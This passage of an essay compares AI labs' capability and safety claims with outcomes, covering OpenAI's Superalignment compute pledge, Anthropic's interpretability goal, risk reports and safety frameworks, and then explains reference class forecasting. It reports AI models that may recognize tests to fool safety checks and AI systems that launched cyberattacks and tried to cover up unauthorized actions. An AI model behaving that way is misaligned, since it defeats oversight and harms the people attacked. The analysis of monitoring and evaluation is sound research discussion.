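These examples probably make labs look worse than a random sample of their claims would, because journalists have little reason to write about scores that outsiders confirm. A confirmed score can still leave out what users care about. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did very well on outside tests in November, but that most user feedback was negative, partly because the model often misunderstood what people wanted. Sam Altman had conceded at the launch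 that OpenAI had more to do to make its models "nice to work with". That remark was against his interest, and it predicted users' reactions better than the benchmark scores did.

### How much time AI saves

Claims that AI makes programmers faster are especially hard to check, because a programmer who has done a task with AI can't fairly repeat it without AI, or the reverse. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, addressed this problem with a randomized trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

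The table converts the results into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

In one study, AI made software developers 19 percent slower, yet they believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. Outside experts were even further off, forecasting time savings of nearly 40 percent. Domenic, one of the participants, notes that the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 40 percent. The sample was also small, and the developers knew their projects very well, so they may have had the least to gain from AI.

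The trial shows that sincere people with no product to sell can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up, though it didn't test any lab's claim directly. So an estimate like Dario Amodei's, that some Anthropic teams had become ten times as productive, needs a large discount if it rests on engineers' impressions.

METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025 but later concluded that the data were unreliable (METR, 2026). More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. For example, if AI cut working time by 50 percent for half of all developers and made no difference to the rest, the true average saving would be 25 percent. If every developer who benefited refused to take part, the trial would find no saving.

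Some people reported the new data as proof of an 18 percent speed-up, but METR never claimed this, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research*. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's later estimates still couldn't reliably establish the current gain. The refusals suggest that developers now find AI much more useful, but the first trial is a reason not to treat their opinion as a measurement. The 19 percent slowdown is just as poor a guide to the tools of late 2026, because it came from models that labs have since replaced several times.

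## AI labs' safety forecasts and commitments

AI labs also make public statements about how safe their technology is or will become, and outsiders can rarely check these statements by rerunning a test. Some are forecasts of research progress, such as when scientists will be able to tell whether a model is lying by looking inside it. Some are pledges about the lab's own conduct, such as how much computing power it will devote to safety research. Others are assurances that the risk from today's models is low. These assurances are the hardest to score, because even a dangerous model can go years without causing a disaster.

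### Superalignment

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which means finding out how to make AI systems far smarter than people do what people intend. OpenAI called this goal "incredibly ambitious" and didn't guarantee success, so it was closer to an aspiration than to a confident forecast. The company also made a firmer pledge, saying it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date", meaning its computing power, to the problem over the same four years.

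Unusually, OpenAI set a test for its research goal, explaining in a footnote that a solution would have to convince the machine learning and safety community. The deadline is July 2027, so the outcome isn't known yet, but success by then looks very unlikely. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Part of the problem has also become harder since then. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring the model than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's was.

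OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a person and then run it on a huge scale. It has made more progress on automating research than on alignment. Its agents now carry out research tasks under human direction, as its research intern goal required, but nobody has shown that they could reliably check a system smarter than themselves.

The promise of computing power is easier to judge, since OpenAI controlled the supply. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received close to 20 percent of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Managers also routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1 to 2 percent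 of the company's computing power (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #16*).

Whether that breaks the pledge depends partly on the schedule. One of Kahn's sources listed several possible readings of the 20 percent and said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate it.

| Reading of the pledge | Share due in the first year | Result for the team |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | 20% | missed by a wide margin |
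| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | very probably missed |
| 20% in total, mostly in the fourth year | 1–2% | not due until July 2027 |

The percentages in the table don't have quite the same base. The pledge was for a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, while the *New Yorker*'s figure seems to be a share of what the company had at the time. OpenAI's computing power would have had to reach two and a half times its July 2023 level for 2 percent of it to equal 5 percent of the July 2023 total.

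Most of these sources were anonymous, and some may have spoken to both publications, so they can't be counted as ten independent witnesses. They also disagreed about details such as when the shortage began. But their accounts agree on the main point, and Leike complained publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to the *New Yorker*, OpenAI disputes only a narrower accusation, that it kept its better hardware for work that made money.

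In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on AI safety research. OpenAI replied that it would, over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Its main answer was that the pledge had never been for one team, and Sam Altman then described it as covering "safety efforts across the entire company" in a post quoted by NDTV (2024).

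OpenAI is partly right. In its 2023 announcement, it called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. But it promised the computing power for superintelligence alignment, and described its safety work on current products such as ChatGPT as additional. If that work now counts toward the pledge, it has become much easier to meet.

Growth makes the promise easier still to keep. If a company's computing power triples every year, it has 27 times as much after three years, and a fifth of the original amount is only 0.7 percent of the total. The senators' question left out the words "secured to date", so a reader could easily think that OpenAI had promised a fifth of all the computing power it would ever own.

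OpenAI's leaders may not have expected to keep the pledge. Leike told the *New Yorker* that the announcement was "a pretty effective retention tool". According to the same article, when he complained about the shortage, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told him to stop because the commitment had never been realistic. This is a second-hand account of a private conversation, but if it is accurate, at least one senior executive privately expected less than the company had publicly promised. That would be evidence of strategic misrepresentation rather than optimism.

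### Interpretability by 2027

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei compared the ideal tool to an MRI scanner that could find hidden problems, such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Anthropic's goal was to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also made a more cautious bet that a true "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years.

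The shorter deadline mattered because Amodei thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and researchers had a lot left to do. They had found more than 30 million features, patterns of activity that match recognizable concepts, in one medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so they had probably found 3 percent or less of the features in the model they studied.

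The goal is hard to score. "By 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year, and Amodei didn't define "reliably" or list the problems. More fundamentally, nobody knows how many problems a model has. Anthropic had run an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it. If investigators find nine of ten planted flaws, their success rate is 90 percent. But that rate may not apply to flaws that arise by accident, and no one can count the flaws that every method misses.

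On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities over the previous year. It had moved from trying to fully understand how models work by breaking them into parts to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explained that models were doing more of their thinking without writing it down, and that Anthropic needed to investigate incidents in which its models had misbehaved. A complete account of a model had also proved difficult to produce.

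This scales back the aim of full understanding, but not necessarily the 2027 goal of detecting problems. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been easier to develop, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. These tools are aimed more directly at detection than the older research was, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Anthropic has therefore almost certainly missed the goal if the deadline is January 1, 2027, but may still meet it if the deadline is the end of that year.

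Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to solve practical problems and measure the results. The two teams used similar methods, so their decisions aren't independent evidence, but both suggest that full understanding is further away than many researchers had hoped.

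Anthropic has reached a narrower research goal early. In February 2026, it set a goal of matching, by January 1, 2027, everything that participants could find in its public bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for getting past a model's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It had "moderate confidence" of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on October 6, after 229 of the 316 days it had allowed, a delay factor of 0.7.

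Anthropic judged its own success, and one completed goal can't show how often it meets its goals. But it had named a date, a comparison and a rough level of confidence in advance, and it already had a technical approach in mind. Full interpretability, by contrast, may need ideas that nobody has had yet. Armstrong and Sotala made the same distinction for AI in general, between problems with a known approach and problems that need new ideas.

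### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric, based on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, each scored at least 60 percent.

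These percentages measure what companies disclosed more than what they did. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some of those eleven may have had excellent security without disclosing it, since the details could help someone steal the weights. A company could also publish an impressive policy and ignore it.

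The researchers blame the design of the commitments as well as the companies. The wording was often vague, and the White House set up no way to monitor the companies' conduct or report it to the public. Two years later, much of what the companies had done was still unclear. OpenAI's high score doesn't cover its Superalignment pledge, which wasn't one of the eight commitments.

One of the commitments companies made around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 is easy to check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining which risks it considers intolerable and what it will do if a model approaches them. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still hadn't published a framework in November 2025. At most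 60 percent therefore met the deadline, although the promise required only writing a document and putting it online.

The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. This promise is weaker than it sounds because each company sets its own thresholds. A company whose model is about to cross one can raise the threshold instead of improving its safeguards or stopping.

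Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored poorly, which Stelling and colleagues accept may be natural for a young field, since those industries have had decades of practice. Many commitments were also too vague for anyone to check later whether the company had kept them, which is a more serious problem for judging the companies' records than the low scores.

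Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them. Google had labelled the first release experimental, so whether it broke the commitments depends partly on whether they cover experimental releases.

Outside reviewers could settle some of these disputes. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that AI companies should pay independent experts to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to such reviews.

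In September 2026, several companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. It will be much easier to check whether each company has hired an auditor than to find out what the auditor is allowed to examine.

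### The labs' own rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their first frameworks before or around the time of the Seoul summit. All three require the lab to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. In its original policy, from September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. OpenAI's December 2023 framework barred the release of any model whose risk was still above "medium" after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and aimed to have it in force by early 2025.

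All three labs have revised these documents, usually making some parts stricter and others looser.

| Revision | Stricter | Looser | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | security recommendations; a plan for deceptive models | adoption may depend on what other companies do | the measures protect society only if the whole industry uses them |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | research on newer risks, such as models hiding their abilities | persuasion dropped from the main risks; safeguards may change if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | usage rules suit persuasion better; rivals can change the overall risk |
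| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | manipulation and resistance to shutdown added | none of note | new research on these risks |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | public research goals and regular risk reports | pledge to pause on its own dropped | a lone pause wouldn't help if rivals carried on |

OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks in its safety framework five months before Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, a closely related risk, to its own. So the labs' frameworks didn't only get weaker over time, and Google DeepMind didn't accept OpenAI's reason for removing persuasion.

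The labs have kept some burdensome promises. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without being certain that the model required them. In July OpenAI made a similar decision about the biological risks of its ChatGPT agent. But eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that came with those safeguards, so that the standard no longer required Anthropic to stop the most sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

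The labs defend their revisions partly by arguing that nobody can write good rules for a technology that changes this fast without correcting them later. Anthropic has always called its approach "iterative", and it publishes each new version with the changes marked. Three versions took effect within ten weeks in 2026, on April 29, May 26 and July 8. The company's August risk report lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons.

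This defence is partly reasonable. A lab that discovers that a threshold measures the wrong thing should change it, and announcing the change is far better than quietly ignoring the rule. But a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive, which is also when a lab has the strongest reason to revise it. If a lab can revise the promise whenever it would have to pause, others can't rely on it, even if the lab announces every change.

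The labs' other defence is that what they can achieve depends on their rivals' conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also argued that a leading lab can pull others towards better practices, for example when job candidates tell rival companies that they chose Anthropic for its safety work. A lab that stopped would lose most of that influence.

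The argument may well be right, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had several strong rivals. Planners should allow for competition, just as they should allow for the growing scope of a construction project. OpenAI at least wrote its exception down before using it. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders could check only the announcement. A pledge with this kind of exception also depends on the least careful rival, since one careless release can free every lab that made a similar pledge.

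Anthropic has since given some evidence that it will still slow down alone. On November 30, 2026, it postponed its latest model by six weeks to develop better protections against unauthorized hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This is better evidence than another document would be, because the delay is costly. Amodei said he could extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

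The delay is also narrower than some headlines suggested. It applies only to general release, so Anthropic can keep training its models and using them internally, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Six weeks from the announcement is January 11, 2027. If Anthropic releases the model around then, outsiders will want to know what improved during the delay. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by January 15, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

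Each version of a safety framework needs its own score, as with Foxconn's revised jobs target. Even if Anthropic complied fully with its 2026 policy, someone who relied on its 2023 pledge to pause would still have been misled.

### Assurances that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the chance that the company's own models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. It concluded that the risk was low, based on eight main claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they were "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hadn't noticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent many kinds of harm anyway.

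An assurance of low risk is harder to check than a launch date because there is no set day on which it proves right or wrong. Suppose a listener thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000, as a lab believes, or 1 in 10. A year without a catastrophe is 99.9 percent likely if the lab is right and 90 percent likely if the risk is 1 in 10, so one such year should raise the listener's confidence in the lab only from 50 to about 53 percent. Ten such years should raise it to about 74 percent. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but by then relying on the assurance would already have caused harm.

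Even this calculation overstates how much long experience shows, because it assumes that the risk stays the same. Labs replace their models every few months, and a year without incidents is weak evidence about the models that come next. Waymo's safety record has a similar problem because its software keeps changing, but Waymo can at least count crashes.

Outsiders can still examine the reasoning behind an assurance. Anthropic supported its claim about unnoticed misalignment with four arguments, based on its earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, how it had trained the models being assessed, and its tests of them. Having four arguments helps less if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose two safety checks would each miss a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both will miss it only 1 percent of the time. But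 if the model fools both checks by recognizing that it is being tested, both could miss it 10 percent of the time. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

On October 20, 2026, METR, which ran the randomized trial of programmers, published a review of this part of the report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

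A lab's reason for calling a model safe matters at least as much as the conclusion. If the model is safe because its goals are good, a more capable model with the same goals may be safe too, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, the assurance might not apply to the next release. Anthropic warns that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger, and labs have recently underestimated how fast their models would improve in mathematics.

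METR also saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have been too reassured, even though its main conclusion was probably correct. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, but that can't replace an outsider's review, since Claude's own trustworthiness was part of what was being assessed. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who are meant to have access similar to an employee's.

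Smaller incidents are the closest thing to an outcome that safety forecasts can be scored against. Lindsey acknowledges that AI systems, including Claude, have launched cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they don't refute the claim that catastrophic risk is low, but they are common enough to count. Before releasing a model, a lab could publish how many such incidents it expects and what share its monitors will catch, and an outside evaluator could compare those figures with the logs a few months later.

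## How to turn a track record into a discount

A town expecting a new factory has to decide how many houses to approve before it knows how many people the factory will hire. If it knows how similar pledges turned out, it can correct the company's figure instead of believing or ignoring it. The standard method for this is reference class forecasting. It grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work on the outside view, and British officials have used it for large public projects for more than twenty years.

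### The method

Flyvbjerg, who brought the method into government planning, describes three steps. Splitting the last one in two makes it easier to see where forecasters go wrong:

1. Choose a class of past cases that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new case.
2. Find out how all of those cases turned out, including the extremes as well as the average.
3. Decide, on evidence, whether the new case is better, worse or about the same as the rest of the class.
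4. Adjust the figure by an amount that depends on how much risk of a miss is acceptable.

Suppose engineers estimate that a British road will cost £100 million. Of the 172 finished roads in Flyvbjerg's reference class, half overran by no more than about 15 percent, and four in five by no more than 32 percent. A government that builds many roads can budget £115 million for this one, because savings on some roads will pay for overruns on others. A town building only one road, with no other money, should budget £132 million. For railways, the two adjustments were 40 and 57 percent.

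HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells British officials to correct costs, benefits and timetables in this way, and supplies standard percentages for departments without good data of their own. The Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an unusual engineering project estimated to cost £100 million. Officials first add 66 percent, which brings the total to £166 million. They can't reduce this adjustment just because they feel confident. In the example, they find a risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it, which lets them cut the adjustment from £66 million to £36 million. The project then costs £110 million, with £36 million in reserve.

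The planners of Edinburgh's tram did something close to that. In 2005, according to Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), they treated the tram as standard civil engineering, a category whose data came from only three projects, all roads. They cut the category's adjustment from 44 percent to 24 percent because they were making progress in managing 237 risks, although nobody could know whether that work had succeeded until construction began. By 2007 they had dropped the adjustment and relied on a 15 percent allowance for risk, which they thought had a 90 percent chance of being enough. The tram overran by 52 percent after inflation. British guidance on railways, which Flyvbjerg had helped write and which was available at the time, recommended an adjustment of 57 percent for an 80 percent chance of staying within budget.

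### Whether it improves accuracy

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003, when the method became compulsory, with an older study of 50 public projects. The average overrun fell from 38 percent to 5 percent. The transport ministry aimed for a 50 percent chance of staying within budget, and 62 percent of the projects stayed within it. American planners, who didn't use the method, aimed for 70 percent, but only 53 percent of their 68 projects stayed within budget.

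The fall from 38 to 5 percent is less impressive than it looks. Park left out cancelled projects, and 35 of the 39 British projects were roads, which usually overrun less than other projects. In Flyvbjerg's data, roads cost an average of 20.4 percent more than estimated. If British planners had added 15 percent to every road budget and changed nothing else, the average overrun would have been 1.204 / 1.15 − 1, or 4.7 percent. Park's figure for the British roads is also 4.7 percent. The closeness of the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the method made budgets more realistic without making roads any cheaper. A listener who discounts a claim likewise needs only a more realistic estimate. Individual projects still ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over.

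*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found mostly favourable results for the method. But in Iceland, road planners' ordinary estimates were already good enough that it added little. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) found that it didn't improve the estimate for a large Danish project, the Signalling Programme. Themsen blamed people with a stake in the project, who had shaped the figures used in the calculation. Cantarelli and colleagues also warn that promoters may lower their first estimate if they know that officials will add to it later. In one study they cite, combining the record of similar projects with a model of the particular project gave smaller errors than using either alone, so a forecaster should still use the project's details.

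Some evidence comes from outside construction too. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) describes a study of 399 political forecasters. Those trained in reasoning with probabilities were more accurate, and comparing each question with similar past cases contributed most to the improvement.

Flyvbjerg expects forecasters who benefit from a misleading figure to have little enthusiasm for the method. This is less of a problem for corporate announcements, because the listener, not the company, makes the correction.

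### A pledge of 10,000 jobs

Suppose a manufacturer pledges 10,000 jobs in return for a state grant. We can compare the pledge with the record in North Carolina, where companies delivered 52 percent of the jobs they pledged and 37 percent of the projects created none.

Multiplying 10,000 by 0.52 gives 5,200 jobs, which is a sensible figure for a state official estimating the total from dozens of such deals but a poor forecast for the town where the factory is supposed to go. If all the projects were the same size, the 63 percent that delivered anything must have averaged 5,200 / 0.63, or about 8,300 jobs for every 10,000 pledged. The town therefore has a 37 percent chance of getting nothing and a 63 percent chance of getting a factory with, on average, about 8,300 jobs. If it builds houses for 5,200 workers straight away, it will probably end up with far too many or far too few. It would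 do better to approve enough land for the larger number and build in stages as the company hires.

The figure of 8,300 depends heavily on the assumption that the projects were equal in size. If the projects that created no jobs had accounted for half of all pledged jobs, the others would have delivered 104 percent of theirs. If the projects that created none had accounted for only a fifth, the others would have delivered 65 percent.

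The town also has to decide whether this pledge is typical, since few grants involve anything like 10,000 jobs. The Michigan deals that made the front page delivered only about a fifth of the promised jobs, which would mean 2,000 here. But some of the North Carolina companies still had time to hire when reporters counted, so 37 percent is probably too high an estimate of the chance of getting no jobs. The town should also consider news about the factory. If the company has ordered its machines and the town now puts the chance of getting no jobs at 10 percent, the average outcome rises to about 7,400 jobs.

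### A launch date

In this invented example, a company announces on January 1, 2027 that it will start selling a household robot in 12 months. Other companies have announced ten similar products. Six of them went on sale, with delay factors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.4. Three are still unfinished after 1.6, 2.5 and 3.0 times the announced period, and one company cancelled its product.

Applying the six finished products' average delay factor of 1.55 gives a launch date of July 2028, which is too early because it leaves out the four products that nobody can buy.

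A better calculation counts each unfinished product for as long as people have been waiting for it. By a delay factor of 1.5, four of the ten products had launched and 60 percent had not. The product still unfinished at 1.6 then drops out of the count, because its outcome after that point is unknown. One of the remaining five launched at 2.0, so the unlaunched share falls by a fifth, from 60 to 48 percent. One of the remaining four launched at 2.4, so the share falls by a quarter, to 36 percent. The cancelled product stays in the count as one that never launches. Medical researchers use the same calculation, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, when some patients leave a study before it ends.

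| Date | Delay factor | Chance that the robot is on sale |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 1.0 | 10% |
| July 2028 | 1.5 | 40% |
| January 2029 | 2.0 | 52% |
| Late May 2029 | 2.4 | 64% |

The remaining 36 percent covers every later date and the possibility that the robot never goes on sale. A supplier can use this range to decide when to hire staff and how much it can afford to lose if the robot never goes on sale. A single corrected date would leave out that possibility.

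The odds also change as time passes. If the robot still isn't on sale in July 2028, the chance that it will launch in the following six months is 12 in 60, or 20 percent. By then, the company may well be calling it nearly ready. The supplier should raise the estimate if the company is already shipping robots to testers, but a new promise alone is weak evidence from a company that has just missed its last one.

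With only ten cases, any of these percentages could easily be wrong by 15 points. The choice of reference class matters at least as much. Self-driving cars would be a much harsher comparison, since only three of ten companies kept their earliest promise within twice the time they had announced.

### A capability forecast

Suppose a lab says that within a year its models will be able to do a small company's accounts without supervision. The listener has to correct a probability for a claim like this. All the inputs in this example are invented.

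Before hearing the forecast, the listener put the chance at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. The listener also thinks that the lab would make this forecast in 60 percent of the cases where it was going to come true and in 20 percent of the cases where it wasn't. The statement is therefore three times likelier if it is true. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by that ratio:

(1 / 4) × 3 = 3 / 4.

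Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 3 in 7, or 43 percent.

If the lab would make the forecast whether or not the ability is coming, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 20 percent, as it did for warnings that double as advertising. A forecast should lower the estimate only if labs are more likely to make one when the ability isn't coming, though people who are tired of hype sometimes lower their estimate each time they hear more of it.

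A lab's silence can also be informative. In the original example, the lab would say nothing in 40 percent of the cases where the ability was coming and in 80 percent of the cases where it wasn't, so silence should lower the estimate to 11 percent.

If a second lab agrees based on its own evidence, and it is also three times as likely to make the claim when the claim is true as when it is false, the estimate rises from 43 to 69 percent. If the second lab is only repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 43 percent.

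The starting figure should come from evidence other than the lab's statement, such as the trend in test scores or a forecast that outsiders made before the lab spoke. Lab leaders' forecasts since 2023 came true in three of nine cases, but that 33 percent is the success rate of forecasts that a lab chose to make. A listener who starts from it and then applies Bayes' rule counts the statement twice. The hit rate is still a useful check on the final answer. Here the final answer of 43 percent is a little above the hit rate, and nine cases are too few to show which is closer to the truth.

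### What should make the discount larger or smaller

Four questions help set the size of a discount: who controls the outcome, how soon and how clearly anyone can check it, what the speaker would lose if the projection proved wrong, and whether the speaker has its own track record.

A company that controls the outcome doesn't have to guess what customers or regulators will do, so its projection usually needs a narrower range. But it can still change its plans, as Alphabet and Amazon apparently did with their 2025 spending. When the outcome also depends on someone else, such as the owner of the land under a gas pipeline, the reader needs a track record from projects that faced a similar obstacle.

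Quick, clear checks make false statements riskier. Suppose the accounting forecast came with a public test next month, so the lab would make it in only 5 percent of cases where it was false. The ratio would rise from 3 to 12, and the listener's estimate from 43 to 75 percent. A forecast for 2035 with no agreed test gives the speaker years of attention before anyone can object. A short horizon also leaves less time for unexpected events to upset the forecast.

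Projections can be biased in either direction, so it helps to ask whether the speaker would be hurt more by projecting too high or too low. Short-term profit guidance often needs an upward adjustment, because missing it hurts a company more than beating it. A start-up that will run out of money unless it impresses investors this month is hurt more by a modest projection, so its figures are more likely to need a discount.

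As a speaker's own record grows, it should gradually replace the record of the class. A simple way to combine them is to treat the class record as a number of imaginary earlier cases. For example, if companies of a certain kind meet 30 percent of their deadlines and the listener gives that rate the weight of ten cases, it counts as 3 hits in 10. A company that has met four of its own five deadlines then has 7 hits in 15, or 47 percent. Once it has met 40 of 50 in total, the estimate rises to 43 in 60, or 72 percent. The weight of ten is a judgment, and it should be higher if companies in the class tend to have similar records.

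A speaker's projections can be wrong most of the time and still be easy to correct, if the errors are consistent. If an executive's products always take about twice as long as announced, doubling the announced time gives a good forecast. Projections from someone who is sometimes early and sometimes five years late are much harder to correct.

Keeping a separate record for each speaker also discourages companies from inflating their figures to offset the discount they expect, because exaggerating leads to a larger discount next time.

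### Objections

**Any reference class can be disputed, and the choice can matter a lot.** In Oxford Global Projects' international data on IT projects, the median project finished on schedule, but the median British project took 51 percent longer than planned. A British project with a 12-month schedule should therefore take 12 months according to the international data, or about 18 according to the British data. To be 80 percent sure of finishing in time, its managers should allow 19 months using the international data, or 29 using the British data. The international figures are more stable because they come from 1,318 projects. The British class has only 36, which is still above the firm's recommended minimum of 20, but its projects are more similar to the new one.

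The best approach is to work out the answer for every reasonable reference class and see whether the decision changes. If a hospital can keep its old software running for three years, for example, it doesn't need to settle which class is right. Choosing the classes before looking at their results makes it harder to pick a convenient one.

But the objection holds when nothing similar has ever happened. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so engineers have had to compare it with other new and complicated projects, as Cantarelli and colleagues describe. Machines that outperform people at everything have even fewer precedents. Different reasonable reference classes could put their arrival anywhere from a few years away to never, a range too wide to help much.

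**AI progress in 2025 and 2026 was faster than many sceptics expected.** OpenAI's own forecast about mathematics in 2026 was far too cautious, and anyone who automatically doubled the time in every AI forecast was even further off. The objection is therefore right about blanket scepticism.

The method still works, because it can correct a figure in either direction. Adding the 2026 results to the reference class would move forecasts about mathematics earlier. It would change forecasts about replacing workers much less, because that has tended to happen later than predicted, so the two subjects need separate records. The recent surprises justify a wider range that includes much earlier dates, but they are too closely related to one another to show that the next forecast will also be too cautious.

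**Labs hold private information.** Their staff see test results and unreleased models months before anyone else. This is a good reason to apply a small discount to claims about what an existing model will do in the next few months, but a weaker one for forecasts about 2032, which depend on research that nobody has done yet.

Private information also helps outsiders only if it affects what the lab says. If a lab would make the same confident statement after good and bad test results, outsiders learn nothing from the statement. People also don't always use what they know, as the curriculum expert on Kahneman's team showed. A lab that wants outsiders to rely on its private evidence can show the results to an independent evaluator, or publish a test and a probability before the deadline.

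People collect famous failures, but a discount based on them would have been much too large for most of the projects in two infrastructure studies. Chapman's study of Swedish roads and railways found that costs typically ran only 2.7 percent over budget, and that 93 percent of the road projects achieved their intended benefits. *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) found that 75 percent of the projects in its sample did better than expected, while 25 percent failed.

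Discounting too much can also cause losses. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022) examined how reference class forecasting would have changed the World Bank's decisions on 57 hydropower projects. It would have prevented some projects that lost money, but rejecting good projects would have lost more than this saved. Planners can easily make this mistake if they raise cost estimates without checking whether benefit estimates tend to be too low.

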